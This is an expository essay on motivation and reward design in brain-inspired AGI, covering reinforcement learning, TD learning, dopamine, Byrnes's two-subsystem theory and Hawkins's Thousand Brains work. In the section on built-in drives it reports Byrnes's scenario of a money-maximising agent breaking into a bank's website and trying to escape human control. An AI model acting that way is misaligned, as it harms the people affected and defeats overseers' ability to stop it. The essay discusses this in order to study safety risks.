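# Motivation and reward design in brain-inspired designs for general AI

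## Reward, value and drives in a learning system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, including long projects that it runs without help. Brain-like AGI would do this using learning and planning methods similar to the human brain's. Anyone who tries to build it will have to explain how the system comes to understand the world and what makes it do one thing rather than another, which is the problem of motivation.

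Even a machine that could perfectly predict the results of its actions would need something else to rank them. It would predict that the room cools if it opens the window and stays warm if it leaves the window shut, but neither prediction favours one outcome over the other. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns its own model of each game it plays. He argues that MuZero would produce random moves forever if programmers fixed its reward at zero. He infers this from how the algorithm works and does not report an experiment, but the inference looks sound. Programmers could add a bonus for exploring, but that bonus would itself be a reward.

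### The parts of a reinforcement learner

The usual engineering approach is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score as it can. No teacher shows the agent the correct action. After it acts, a rule called a reward function scores what is happening now, for example with a positive number for reaching a charging station or a negative number for hitting a wall.

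Actions have delayed effects, so an agent that always took the best-paying next step would often do badly. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. As Andrew Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ at 0 maximizes only the next reward, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

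The value function, V(s), is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from situation s onwards. A situation that brings no reward itself can still have a high value because rewards usually follow it. The agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from experience, and much of the technical effort in RL goes into doing this efficiently.

Many designs use a critic, which holds the value function, and an actor, which chooses actions. After each step, an actor-critic system compares the critic's earlier estimate with a better-informed one and uses the difference to train both components. The critic changes its estimates to make the difference smaller next time. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turned out better than the critic had estimated, and less likely to repeat one that turned out worse.

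Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the results of actions they have not taken. In model-based planning, an agent uses this model to compare possible courses of action before acting. For example, a planner that learns a shop has closed can drop the trip at once, whereas an agent with no model may have to walk there several times before its estimate of the shop's value falls. Planners cannot simulate forever, so they commonly simulate a limited number of steps and use the critic's estimate for the value of everything after that.

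### Hunger, a restaurant and a booking

Reward, value, drive and goal are easy to confuse, but the example of a man who has skipped lunch shows how they differ. An innate drive is a built-in term of the reward function. Hunger is one such drive, and it makes eating rewarding when the body is short of food, without any learning. The reward is what the function yields at a particular moment, as when the man eats a bowl of noodles at a restaurant near his office. Over several visits the restaurant itself gains value, so that seeing its sign or just thinking of the place raises his expectation of a good meal. A goal is an outcome that he represents and plans towards, such as eating there at eight that evening. He knows the restaurant fills up on Fridays, so he phones to book a table because this serves his goal, even though no innate drive rewards phone calls.

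Reward, value, drive and goal can vary separately. If the cook leaves, the reward drops at the next meal, but the value stays high until a few poor dinners have lowered it. If the man eats a large sandwich at six, the noodles will bring him less reward, but he may keep the booking because a friend is coming. His neighbour has the same hunger drive but a quite different goal for the evening, having learned about different restaurants.

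Usage of these terms varies. RL textbooks often describe the reward signal as defining the agent's goal, and neuroscientists use "primary rewards" for what others call innate drives. It helps to reserve "goal" for the outcome the agent represents. The designer of an RL agent writes the reward function, but the agent's goals emerge from learning and may differ from what the designer intended.

### Learning where the food is

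Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard method for spreading value from a reward back to the things that come before it. After each step, the agent applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, and r is the reward it received in between. The term r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of how good s was, made one step later with a little more evidence, and V(s) is the old estimate. The bracket is a prediction error, which is positive if things went better than the agent expected and negative if they went worse. The learning rate α sets how much of the error goes into the correction. Because the agent corrects one guess using a later guess, it can learn before it sees the final outcome. Mathematicians have proved that for a fixed way of behaving, and with a separate stored value for each situation, the estimates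 converge on the right values so long as α is small enough or shrinks suitably over time.

Suppose a fox leaves its den, crosses a stream and reaches a berry bush, where it eats. The only reward is 10, for eating. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. The trip ends with the meal, so the value of whatever comes next is 0.

On the first trip, the fox reaches the stream and then the bush with no prediction error, because it expected no reward and got none. Then it eats. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the fox adds half of that to its estimate of the bush's value, which is now 5.

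On the second trip, the bush already has a value of 5, so the error on the step from stream to bush is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. This raises the stream's value to 2.25, although there has never been any food there. Eating gives an error of 10 − 5 = 5, which raises the bush's value to 7.5.

On the third trip, the den gains value for the first time. Arriving at the stream gives an error of 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025, which raises the den's value to about 1.01. Arriving at the bush gives an error of 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, which raises the stream's value to 4.5. The meal now gives an error of only 2.5.

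| Place | Start | After trip 1 | After trip 2 | After trip 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Den | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 8.1 |
| Stream | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Bush | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

After enough trips, the values settle at the figures in the last column, each 0.9 times the next one along the route. The berries still bring a reward of 10 then, but the prediction error at the meal is zero because the fox fully expects them. If the fox finds the bush bare, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the bush's value falls to 5.

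The example leaves out choice, since this fox always walks the same way. In an actor-critic system, the same errors would also change which way it walks. The arithmetic does not depend on what is rewarded. If chewing bark gave a reward of 10, the same rule would spread value back along the route to the nearest tree.

### The same learner with its reward reversed

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an RL program's source code but has a massive influence on what the program ends up doing. His example is an agent like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, learning to play Othello, in which players capture each other's discs and whoever has more at the end wins. If the reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the agent gets better and better at winning, but if only the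 signs are swapped, it gets better and better at losing. Byrnes reasons that if the first agent would have become superhuman at Othello, the second would become superhuman at what is in effect a different game.

Losing on purpose takes skill. A player who moves at random will sometimes win by accident, and if the opponent is also trying to lose, the player has to manoeuvre them into capturing discs. The reversed learner would therefore be as competent as the original, but would use that competence to lose.

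People have built Othello programs of roughly this kind. In *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it* (December 2019), Edogawa reported on one by Takuma Yoshida, a programmer at a Tokyo AI company who had first meant to write the strongest player he could. The program trained a million times, with success defined as holding fewer discs at the end. Against more than 400,000 people, it had won about 4,000 games and lost 1.29 million, roughly three wins in every thousand. *Egaroucen* (2021) is closer to a simple reversal. Its programmer took Egaroucid 5 Light, which had won a contest for strong Othello programs, and set it to reduce its own discs. Neither program is a clean test of Byrnes's example, because Yoshida also wrote in a willingness to give up the corners, the best squares on the board, and Egaroucen is not described as a reinforcement learner. Still, both show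 how much behaviour changes when the measure of success is reversed.

Othello is also the easy case, because the rules determine who has won and a programmer can write the test in about a line. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent test for an agent that acts in the wider world and ought to care about the people in it. Byrnes complains that a 300-page RL textbook will probably give a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and the rest to how to maximise it, and that neuroscientists who work close to AI show a similar imbalance. Some of this is a sensible division of labour, since a learning method that works for any reward function is more useful than one that works for a single case, but someone eventually has to specify the reward function.

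### A short guide to the brain

Anyone who describes the brain in RL terms would say that evolution has already given animals a reward function, which is why designers of brain-like AGI keep returning to a handful of brain regions. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, does much of the work of perception, language and planning, so it is the obvious candidate for the location of the world model. Nearly all of it sends signals to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions and to attach value to what the animal senses. Some neuroscientists place the actor in the upper part of the striatum and the critic in the lower part. This proposal fits the anatomy but surely simplifies it. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells on each side of the brain, learns which sights, sounds and smells go with danger, food and other things that matter to the animal.

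Byrnes locates the innate drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he treats as a separate subsystem from the regions that learn. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors hunger, thirst and body temperature and controls the release of many hormones. In rodents, it also contains small groups of cells that coordinate behaviours such as aggression and parenting. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing and many reflexes, including turning the head towards a sudden noise.

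Most dopamine neurons have their cell bodies in two clusters in the midbrain. Each neuron has a highly branched fibre that makes roughly 500,000 contacts with cells elsewhere, especially in the striatum. In 1996, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski set out the reward-prediction-error account, in which short bursts and pauses in these neurons' activity carry the error term of the TD rule, not the reward itself. Wolfram Schultz's laboratory had already recorded this pattern in monkeys. At first, many of the neurons fired when a drop of apple juice arrived. Once a light reliably came before the juice, they fired at the light and stopped responding to the juice. If the monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, their firing fell below its resting rate at about the time the juice was due. The error for the fox's meal follows the same pattern. It is 10 when the berries are a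 surprise, zero when the fox expects them and finds them, and −10 when it expects them and they are missing.

Later experiments indicated that the bursts cause learning rather than merely accompany it. Mice came to prefer the side of a chamber where experimenters had set off dopamine bursts with flashes of light. However, TD learning does not match all the findings. When a reward comes early, the simplest TD model predicts a dip in dopamine activity at the usual time, but Schultz's group did not find one. Different groups of dopamine neurons also respond differently, which makes a single broadcast number look too simple. Even if the match were perfect, something else would have to determine which events count as rewarding, because an error signal can only compare expected reward with actual reward.

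### Five views of where motives come from

Researchers who design general AI, or theorise about minds like ours, have given five main accounts of motivation. Byrnes holds in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires come directly or indirectly from innate drives centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that a brain-like AGI would likewise have a reward function, which its programmers would write. Others expect people to specify goals for a system whose learned model of the world contains none. A third group treats motivation as regulation: the agent tries to keep each of its homeostatic needs, such as energy or warmth, near a target instead of maximising it. Supporters of active inference do without a separate reward, because in their theory an agent acts to reduce uncertainty and to make its observations match built-in expectations, which include its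 preferences. Finally, some researchers think an agent would learn most of its motives during its life, so designers would need to build in comparatively few.

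## The view that a small hardwired system must steer a general learner

Byrnes places the innate drives in a small part of the brain that does little learning. The rest, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, produces nothing useful at first and learns with help from the small part's signals. Byrnes first published this account in 2022 as a series of posts and revised it in 2026. He expects a brain-like AGI to have the same two parts.

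### Which parts start untrained

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A system learns from scratch if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something during the animal's life. A neural network with random initial connection strengths fits this definition, and so does a blank flash drive, which holds no useful information until someone puts some in.

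He places the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum in this group and calls them the learning subsystem. The cortex and striatum, both defined broadly, make up about 80% of the human brain, and the cerebellum about 10%. The steering subsystem consists mostly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from birth, and on this account it must produce everything useful that a newborn does without learning.

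Genes still contribute a great deal to the learning subsystem, including its learning rules, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes would count even a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules as learning from scratch, although he doubts that the real one has nearly that many. He also doesn't think that everything the learning subsystem learns comes from the outside world. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing well by trial and error, and people would rightly call its song innate.

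The steering subsystem also changes with experience, but in a more limited way. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it wins repeated fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores one number and would work no better if it were bigger. He accepts that there could be cases between the two kinds of change, but says the cases he has come across clearly belong to one kind or the other.

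Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to disagree strongly with the claim that the cortex starts out useless, because they think evolution has equipped it with specialised modules. His own confidence comes mainly from assuming for years that he is right and finding that he can still explain what he reads about brains and behaviour. This is some evidence for his view, but he both chooses the findings and judges the explanations, so laboratory evidence on the division between the hardwired system and the learner ought to count for more.

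### Why each part has its own senses

Byrnes compares the contents of the steering subsystem to the dull, specific rules in business software, such as which form to attach to a tax return from Texas. His examples in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* include getting goosebumps when cold. When an animal is underfed, a more elaborate rule makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and makes pain less intense.

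Some of these rules produce behaviour directly. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run away. Hardwiring a response makes sense when a single mistake could be fatal, as it could be for a mouse that had to learn to flee from hawks by trial and error.

The steering subsystem needs information about the world to run such rules, and it has its own sensory processing to provide it. Visual signals go both to the visual cortex, in the learning subsystem, and to the superior colliculus, in the brainstem. Taste signals go both to the gustatory cortex and to a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats this duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees and says he would deliberately build two sensory systems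 into an AGI.

His argument starts with a mouse that sees a diving bird as a dark blob growing in the upper part of its view. Genes can connect a detector for this blob to an escape circuit only if the cells that will detect it are fixed in advance. In the visual cortex, learning determines which cells, if any, come to represent growing dark blobs, so genes cannot specify the connection. A hardwired detector in the brainstem avoids this problem. But no hardwired detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree, so the animal also needs a sensory system that learns.

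The same reasoning applies to reward. To reward a baby for looking at faces, a brainstem circuit has to pick out faces before the cortex has learned what they look like. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone makes this point in an essay for Asterisk magazine, where he describes the superior colliculus as quickly detecting built-in cues for movement, faces and threats. The pairing of a hardwired system with a learning one may be very old. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, a learning centre that Byrnes thinks shares an ancestor with the cortex, and to a separate region called the lateral horn.

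This argument depends on the premise that the visual cortex learns from scratch. If genes could specify a bird detector there, the second visual system might still be useful because it is faster, but it would no longer be necessary.

### The resemblance to the triune brain

This view may remind readers of the "lizard brain", an idea from the triune brain theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan developed and popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, evolution added three layers to the brain one after another. The oldest was a reptilian layer made up of the brainstem and basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The limbic system, made up of the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus, was added around it, and the neocortex, the supposed seat of human intelligence, was added on the outside.

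The theory's three layers do not match what the brain regions do or how they form in the embryo. Its account of evolution is also wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had the forerunners of all three layers.

Byrnes calls the theory rubbish but admits that his own looks like it. He says his does not depend on the same account of how the brain evolved. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had a simple learner and a simple hardwired system that trained it, and that both have since become much more elaborate. He blames the confusion between the two theories partly on others with similar two-part theories, such as the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, who still write of an "old brain" and a "new brain".

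The two theories also divide the brain differently. MacLean grouped the striatum with the brainstem, and the hypothalamus with the amygdala and hippocampus. Byrnes counts the striatum, amygdala and hippocampus as learning regions and groups the hypothalamus with the brainstem. He classifies regions by whether they learn from scratch, regardless of their evolutionary age.

He does think the learner's size matters for intelligence. The telencephalon, a division of the brain that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees and 77% in certain parrots, compared with 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. These figures fit his claim that flexible behaviour requires a very large learning subsystem, but they cover too few animals to establish it. Relative size also does not show whether a region starts untrained.

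Byrnes's reply resolves the historical objection, but a critic could still say that he repeats MacLean's other mistake of dividing a complicated organ into too few parts. Byrnes allows for small exceptions, and he has already had to make a larger one. Earlier versions of the series put the whole telencephalon in the learning subsystem. He has since removed the pallidum, a set of structures next to the striatum, and now regards parts of it as an extension of the brainstem.

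### One way of learning, many species

The best argument for a separate source of motivation comes from comparing species. Squirrel and human cortexes seem to learn in broadly similar ways, yet squirrels become good at burying nuts and humans become good at winning each other's respect. Something other than the learning method must account for much of this difference. Byrnes attributes it to the different rewards that each species' steering subsystem sends. His two Othello agents also learn alike but differ because they receive opposite rewards.

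Differences in body, senses and surroundings surely explain part of the gap between squirrels and humans, but they don't easily explain why squirrels bury nuts. A squirrel in its first autumn has had no chance to learn that a buried nut is worth more than one it eats now. Even if it had, the benefit arrives months after the digging, and an agent that discounts later rewards would give it almost no weight. A built-in reward for burying things would solve both problems.

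Marblestone generalises the point in his Asterisk essay, arguing that survival and reproduction are useless as training signals because an animal that learned only from them would die or fail to mate before it learned anything. In his view, evolution has instead produced many intermediate rewards, for food and warmth but also for play and exploration, which build skills the animal will need later. He suggests that beavers, for example, might find it rewarding to pick up sticks.

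Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed three hypotheses: that brains optimise cost functions, that these functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that learning takes place inside specialised structures suited to particular problems. A cost function measures how badly a system is doing, and the system learns by trying to reduce it, so it is equivalent to a reward function with the sign reversed. One brain area's cost function might measure errors in movement, for instance, while another's measures surprise at what the eyes take in.

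Marblestone and colleagues argue that even a powerful general learning method won't necessarily learn what an animal needs in the order it needs it. A well-timed sequence of cost functions could supply that order. A duckling, for example, first stores a template of its parent, which it can then use to set targets for learning other skills, such as foraging. A brain area that recognises faces might start with a crude cue, such as two dots above a line, and later learn to tell expressions apart using signals related to social reward.

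They also suggest ways to test whether brains have cost functions at all. If a circuit is minimising a cost function, it should recover after an experimenter disturbs its connections, and a good guess at the function should predict the state it returns to. In 2016, such tests were only just becoming feasible, in brain areas that control movement.

The 2016 paper and the comparison between species both give Byrnes's view only limited support. The paper allows a brain area to generate its own cost function locally, and it names the amygdala, which Byrnes treats as a learner, as a possible source of what it calls utility functions. The comparison shows that animals need inherited training signals that differ between species, but those signals could in principle come from circuits scattered through the cortex. To place them in the hypothalamus and brainstem, Byrnes needs the further claim that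 the cortex learns from scratch.

In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone adopts the two-subsystem account. He writes that AI researchers have largely mastered two of their three main ingredients, network architectures and learning rules, but have barely explored the third, the signals that drive training. But he calls the theory far from validated in its details and thinks testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects. He also grants that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model will be of little use to AI safety.

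### From a thought to an action

A hardwired system with no concept of debt or popularity has to guide a learner that has both. It is hard to explain how fixed circuits could connect to learned concepts, and Byrnes's answer shapes his whole account of motivation.

The cycle begins in the cortex, which Byrnes calls the thought generator. In RL terms, it combines the actor and the world model. He uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, such as a memory, a plan or a command to stand up. A person's perceptions and existing beliefs limit which thoughts the cortex can generate. Somebody sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but cannot think that he is doing so.

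Next, a set of learned predictors responds to the thought. Byrnes calls them thought assessors and guesses that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related regions. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, which might be the signal for salivation, goosebumps or crying. Another predicts valence, the overall measure of how good or bad a thought is, so it serves as the critic. The assessors receive signals from the cells that represent the thought, so they can react to an idea alone. If a man thinks of eating the sweet in his pocket, the assessor for sweet tastes becomes active before he moves his hand.

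Byrnes calls this set of predictions a scorecard. It describes any thought in a fixed set of terms that hardwired circuits can use. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It then triggers any hormones and reflexes its rules specify and issues the actual valence. If the valence is clearly positive, the thought gets stronger, persists and can begin to control the muscles. If it is clearly negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.

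Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary fish that reaches a fork in the kelp while swimming home to its cave. The thought of turning right, towards the reef where it feeds, replaces the thought of going home. If the thought of the reef rates lower than the thought of going home, the first plan returns and the fish swims on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. He thinks people decide between the gym and a café in much the same way, by trying out one thought after another.

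Finally, both parts of the learning subsystem adjust. The steering subsystem's signals serve as the correct answers for the assessors, and each assessor changes to predict its own signal better next time. The cortex becomes more likely to generate thoughts with high valence. It also improves its world model by comparing its predictions with the sensory input that follows, which needs no reward.

Actual valence differs slightly from the reward in an RL textbook. The steering subsystem often has no independent information about whether a plan is good, so it returns the assessor's guess unchanged. When it does have such information, for example from the taste of food or the sight of a snake, it can override the guess. Valence is therefore sometimes an estimate of value and sometimes a fresh reward, and Byrnes suspects that it is often a blend. Later guesses can train earlier ones, as with the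 TD rule, but only the overrides add new information about what is good for the animal.

### How a person comes to want cake

Byrnes's worked example is his own supposed longing for prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake with cream and marzipan. He first ate it two years before the story begins. By then, his cortex had spent decades building a world model that could represent eating the cake, but his assessors had not yet learned to rate that experience highly.

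When he took his first bite of prinsesstårta, his taste buds sent signals to the gustatory cortex and the medulla. Hardwired circuits in the brainstem combined the taste with information about the state of his body, then triggered salivation, changes in heart rate and a strongly positive valence. The assessors had predicted only a mild reaction. As when the fox first found berries, the error changed the assessors, and from then on they predicted a strong reaction whenever the concept of eating prinsesstårta became active in his cortex.

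The value that began with the taste was now attached to the concept of prinsesstårta. The brainstem still had no representation of the cake, but it no longer needed one, because the assessors could convert the concept into signals the brainstem could use.

Two years later, an idle thought of the cake crosses his mind. Its valence is slightly positive, so it stays long enough to lead to a thought about how he might get some. He then forms a definite plan to ring a bakery, and makes the call. Earlier in his life, his brain had learned through TD learning that idle thoughts often precede plans and that plans often precede the thing itself. So as soon as the cake became valuable, every stage on the way to it gained some value, and the stages nearest the meal gained the most. Each step from daydream towards action raises the valence, so the more practical thought tends to replace the vaguer one.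 His goal is now to eat that particular cake, although no innate drive refers to it.

If he feels sick when he picks up the phone, ordering still feels unpleasant, even though the cake will not arrive for a week. The assessors predict that the thought of ordering will probably lead to eating, and a hardwired rule lowers the thought's valence because he feels sick. He may order the cake anyway because the predicted value is high enough, or because he pictures himself as a sensible person who plans ahead, and that thought has a positive valence of its own.

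Byrnes's account is weakest on the planning stage. It explains how cake comes to seem good much better than it explains how anyone carries out a plan with ten steps. A vivid daydream about cake probably activates the concept of cake more strongly than the thought of looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs, yet the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. If the assessors responded only to how active the concept was, people would daydream about cake instead of shopping for ingredients. Byrnes answers that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, because people can tell them apart, and that the assessors learn early in life to use it. He does not know what the signal is and says he has no rigorous model of the planning stage.

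### Hunger strikers and higher motives

The desire for cake is easy to trace to a built-in taste for sugar and fat. Byrnes thinks that a hunger-striking prisoner's desire for freedom also comes from innate drives, probably social ones such as those behind pride. He rejects the description of the strike as reason or principle holding an animal urge in check, and thinks the two subsystems work together like connected gears in one machine.

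Byrnes asks why the prisoner cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. Any answer of the form "because freedom leads to something else" only raises the question of why the prisoner cares about that other thing. The chain of reasons has to end in something that simply feels good or bad, and Byrnes thinks only an innate drive can supply that feeling.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes adds an argument from Hume's law, the principle that statements about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. He reasons that the cortex, left to itself, could learn only what is the case. This argument is weaker than his others, because Hume's law concerns logical inference and does not establish which region of the brain makes people care about things. The question about dollar bills is more persuasive, but it shows only that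 some motives must be basic. Byrnes has not explained how any particular drive leads to a hunger strike, and he acknowledges that nobody knows which circuits make him want to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

### Three kinds of built-in drive

An AGI's programmers could copy the human steering subsystem, leave most of it out or write something new. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possibilities into three classes.

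| Class of drive | Possible examples | Found in people? | Expected in AGI by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; attention to people, language and technology | Yes | Yes |
| The rest of the human set | Sympathy, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Usually | No |
| Inventions with no biological model | Raising a bank balance; designing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

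Byrnes is unsure what belongs in the first row. Curiosity probably does, because RL programs had great trouble with the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge until researchers gave them something like curiosity. He thinks an AGI would need it mainly at the start of training. An experienced system would look for new information because doing so had proved useful, but a beginner has no such experience. Curiosity alone might lead nowhere, since a system could spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. So he suspects that an AGI would also need a drive to attend to people and their language, as human babies seem to have.

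Byrnes puts social drives such as sympathy in the second row because he does not think intelligence depends on them. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, language and other people, carry out elaborate plans, and correctly say what is honourable without caring about it. An AI with all their abilities would clearly count as AGI. However, Byrnes concedes that sociopaths have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. His examples therefore show that intelligence is compatible with large differences in social drives, but not that it could develop without any.

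He sees the most danger in the third row. He is sure that an AI researcher asked to build an agent that makes money would include the bank balance in the reward function. He expects this to work for a while, until the agent becomes capable enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website. A more capable agent might try to escape human control so that nobody could stop it from raising the balance.

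Byrnes expects developers to combine the first and third classes because that is the quickest way to build an impressive system. AI researchers gain publications, jobs and grants by building programs that do difficult things. A learning subsystem with some curiosity and a simple reward for the task could do such things, and they could write the reward in an afternoon. To add human sympathy, they would first have to work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce it, which could be extremely complicated and would not make the system any more capable. He therefore thinks they will leave this work until AGI is already running, and that there may not be enough time left to do it. He guesses that AGI will be running 5 to 25 years from now.

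This is a forecast about people's incentives, and Byrnes does not support it with evidence of what any laboratory plans to do. Companies already work hard to make chatbots helpful, so it seems too pessimistic to assume that they would give an AGI nothing to care about except a bank balance. Byrnes answers that chatbots behave well mostly because they imitate human writing, and that the same method would not work for an RL agent.

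Byrnes's second argument does not depend on developers being careless. A drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants also belongs in the third class, and many developers would choose it if they could, but nobody knows how to write it as code. He thinks there may be other invented drives that would make an AGI safe, and he wants researchers to look for them now.

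## The view that people can write the goals themselves

Some of the best-known designers of brain-inspired AI worry less than Byrnes about how to write a machine's drives and put most of their effort into the part that models the world. Hawkins would build that part without drives and give it goals from outside. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, would build in fixed cost functions for the machine to minimize. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning, would have a neural network compute the reward from measurements and users' requests.

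### A map with no wishes

In *Jeff Hawkins*, a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He thinks people do this mainly with the neocortex, which makes up about three-quarters of the brain. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that its circuitry looks much the same in the regions for vision, touch and language, and suggested that they all run the same algorithm. Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory is his attempt to describe that algorithm. It divides the neocortex into about 150,000 columns, each the size of a grain of rice. Each column learns its own models of objects as a sensor moves over them, and the columns vote on which object is being sensed.

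On this view, a model of the world contains no preferences. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can guide a traveller or an invading army but has no goals of its own. He attributes hunger, greed and aggression to the rest of the brain, which he calls the old brain. In his view, engineers can copy the neocortex and leave those drives out. Hawkins thinks people who expect an intelligent machine to start wanting power are mistaking a property of the old brain for a property of intelligence.

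He doesn't want his machines to be idle, though. He hopes, for example, to send robots to Mars to build a habitat for people. His book includes an imaginary conversation that suggests how goals and a map might work together. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that it knows two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the tigers with a burst of stress hormones, and the neocortex drops the plan to cross the field. This is close to Byrnes's cycle, in which the cortex proposes a thought and hardwired circuits evaluate it.

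Hawkins also answers the worry that a machine might pursue a harmful goal and resist anyone who tried to stop it. He thinks the machine would have to do two unlikely things: accept its first request but ignore all later ones, and control enough of the world's resources to defeat every human effort against it. He sees no reason why anyone would design a machine to ignore later requests, and he expects engineers to add safeguards, like the one that makes his car brake for an obstacle whatever the driver is doing with the pedals.

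The uniformity of the neocortex somewhat supports the map comparison. If one circuit handles vision, touch and mathematics, it is hard to see where it would hold a particular wish for food or status. But the comparison leaves out how the map gets made. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, Hawkins says that columns learn only through movement and that, as far as anyone knows, every column has a motor output. Unlike a paper map, which a surveyor draws, the neocortex has to gather its own information, so something has to decide where the eyes or fingers go next.

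### What Monty is trying to do

Anyone who turns the theory into software has to deal with this. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out a plan to build such software as an alternative and complement to deep learning. Viviane Clay, a cognitive scientist, directs the project. Its first system, Monty, consists of "learning modules", which stand in for cortical columns, and "sensor modules", which translate input from a camera or touch sensor into a common format. A learning module can learn an object from a single pass of a touch sensor, or from 14 camera views.

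Nearly everything Monty does so far is perception. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tests it on recognising a standard set of household objects and working out which way they are facing. Some of its movements are simple reactions to what the sensor has just detected, such as following a surface. Others involve goals and depend on what it has learned about objects.

A goal in Monty is a "goal state", a message that describes how something should be, such as the position and angle a sensor should reach. Suppose a learning module can't tell whether it is touching a mug or a tin can. It compares its stored models of the two, finds the place where they differ most and issues a goal state that sends the sensor there. If the sensor finds a handle, the object is a mug. A component called a goal-state generator does this. In *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a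 discussion on the project's forum, a contributor explains that every learning module has one and speculates that it corresponds to layer 5 of a cortical column.

A newcomer to the forum noticed the gap in the map comparison. In *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?*, he pointed out that motivation comes from the old brain in the theory, and asked whether Monty would need some of its own. The reply was that Monty moves to recognise objects or build models of them, and that each learning module currently has a fairly simple internal "motivation" for its movements. An experiment usually ends once Monty has recognised the object.

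Monty's programmers have already given it something like a drive. It is about as harmless as a drive could be, since it only makes Monty look at mugs until it can identify them with high confidence. It would belong in the first row of Byrnes's table of built-in drives, beside curiosity. Still, the team could not build a system that maps the world without giving it a goal.

Goals that involve changing the world are harder. The project plans for one module to split a large goal into smaller ones and pass them on. To make coffee, a module for planning the day could recruit one for the kitchen, which would recruit one for the coffee machine, and so on down to the power button. Much of this does not exist yet. The Thousand Brains Project's 2025 documentation leaves open how to define the goal states for something as simple as pushing a fork across a table. It suggests that an early version might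 rely on a ready-made routine for moving objects, outside the artificial cortex. It also says that the project is still developing its idea of how modules would learn which small changes bring about which large ones.

All of this is about how Monty reaches a goal it already has. The goal at the top of the chain, getting coffee, would come from a person.

### The half that Hawkins leaves out

Byrnes came to the two-part picture of the brain partly through Hawkins's writing, and he agrees that a cortex by itself would have no goals. But in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. Hawkins expects future machines to have goals, so they will need a part that does the old brain's job. The safety of the whole machine depends on how people build that part, but Hawkins says little about it.

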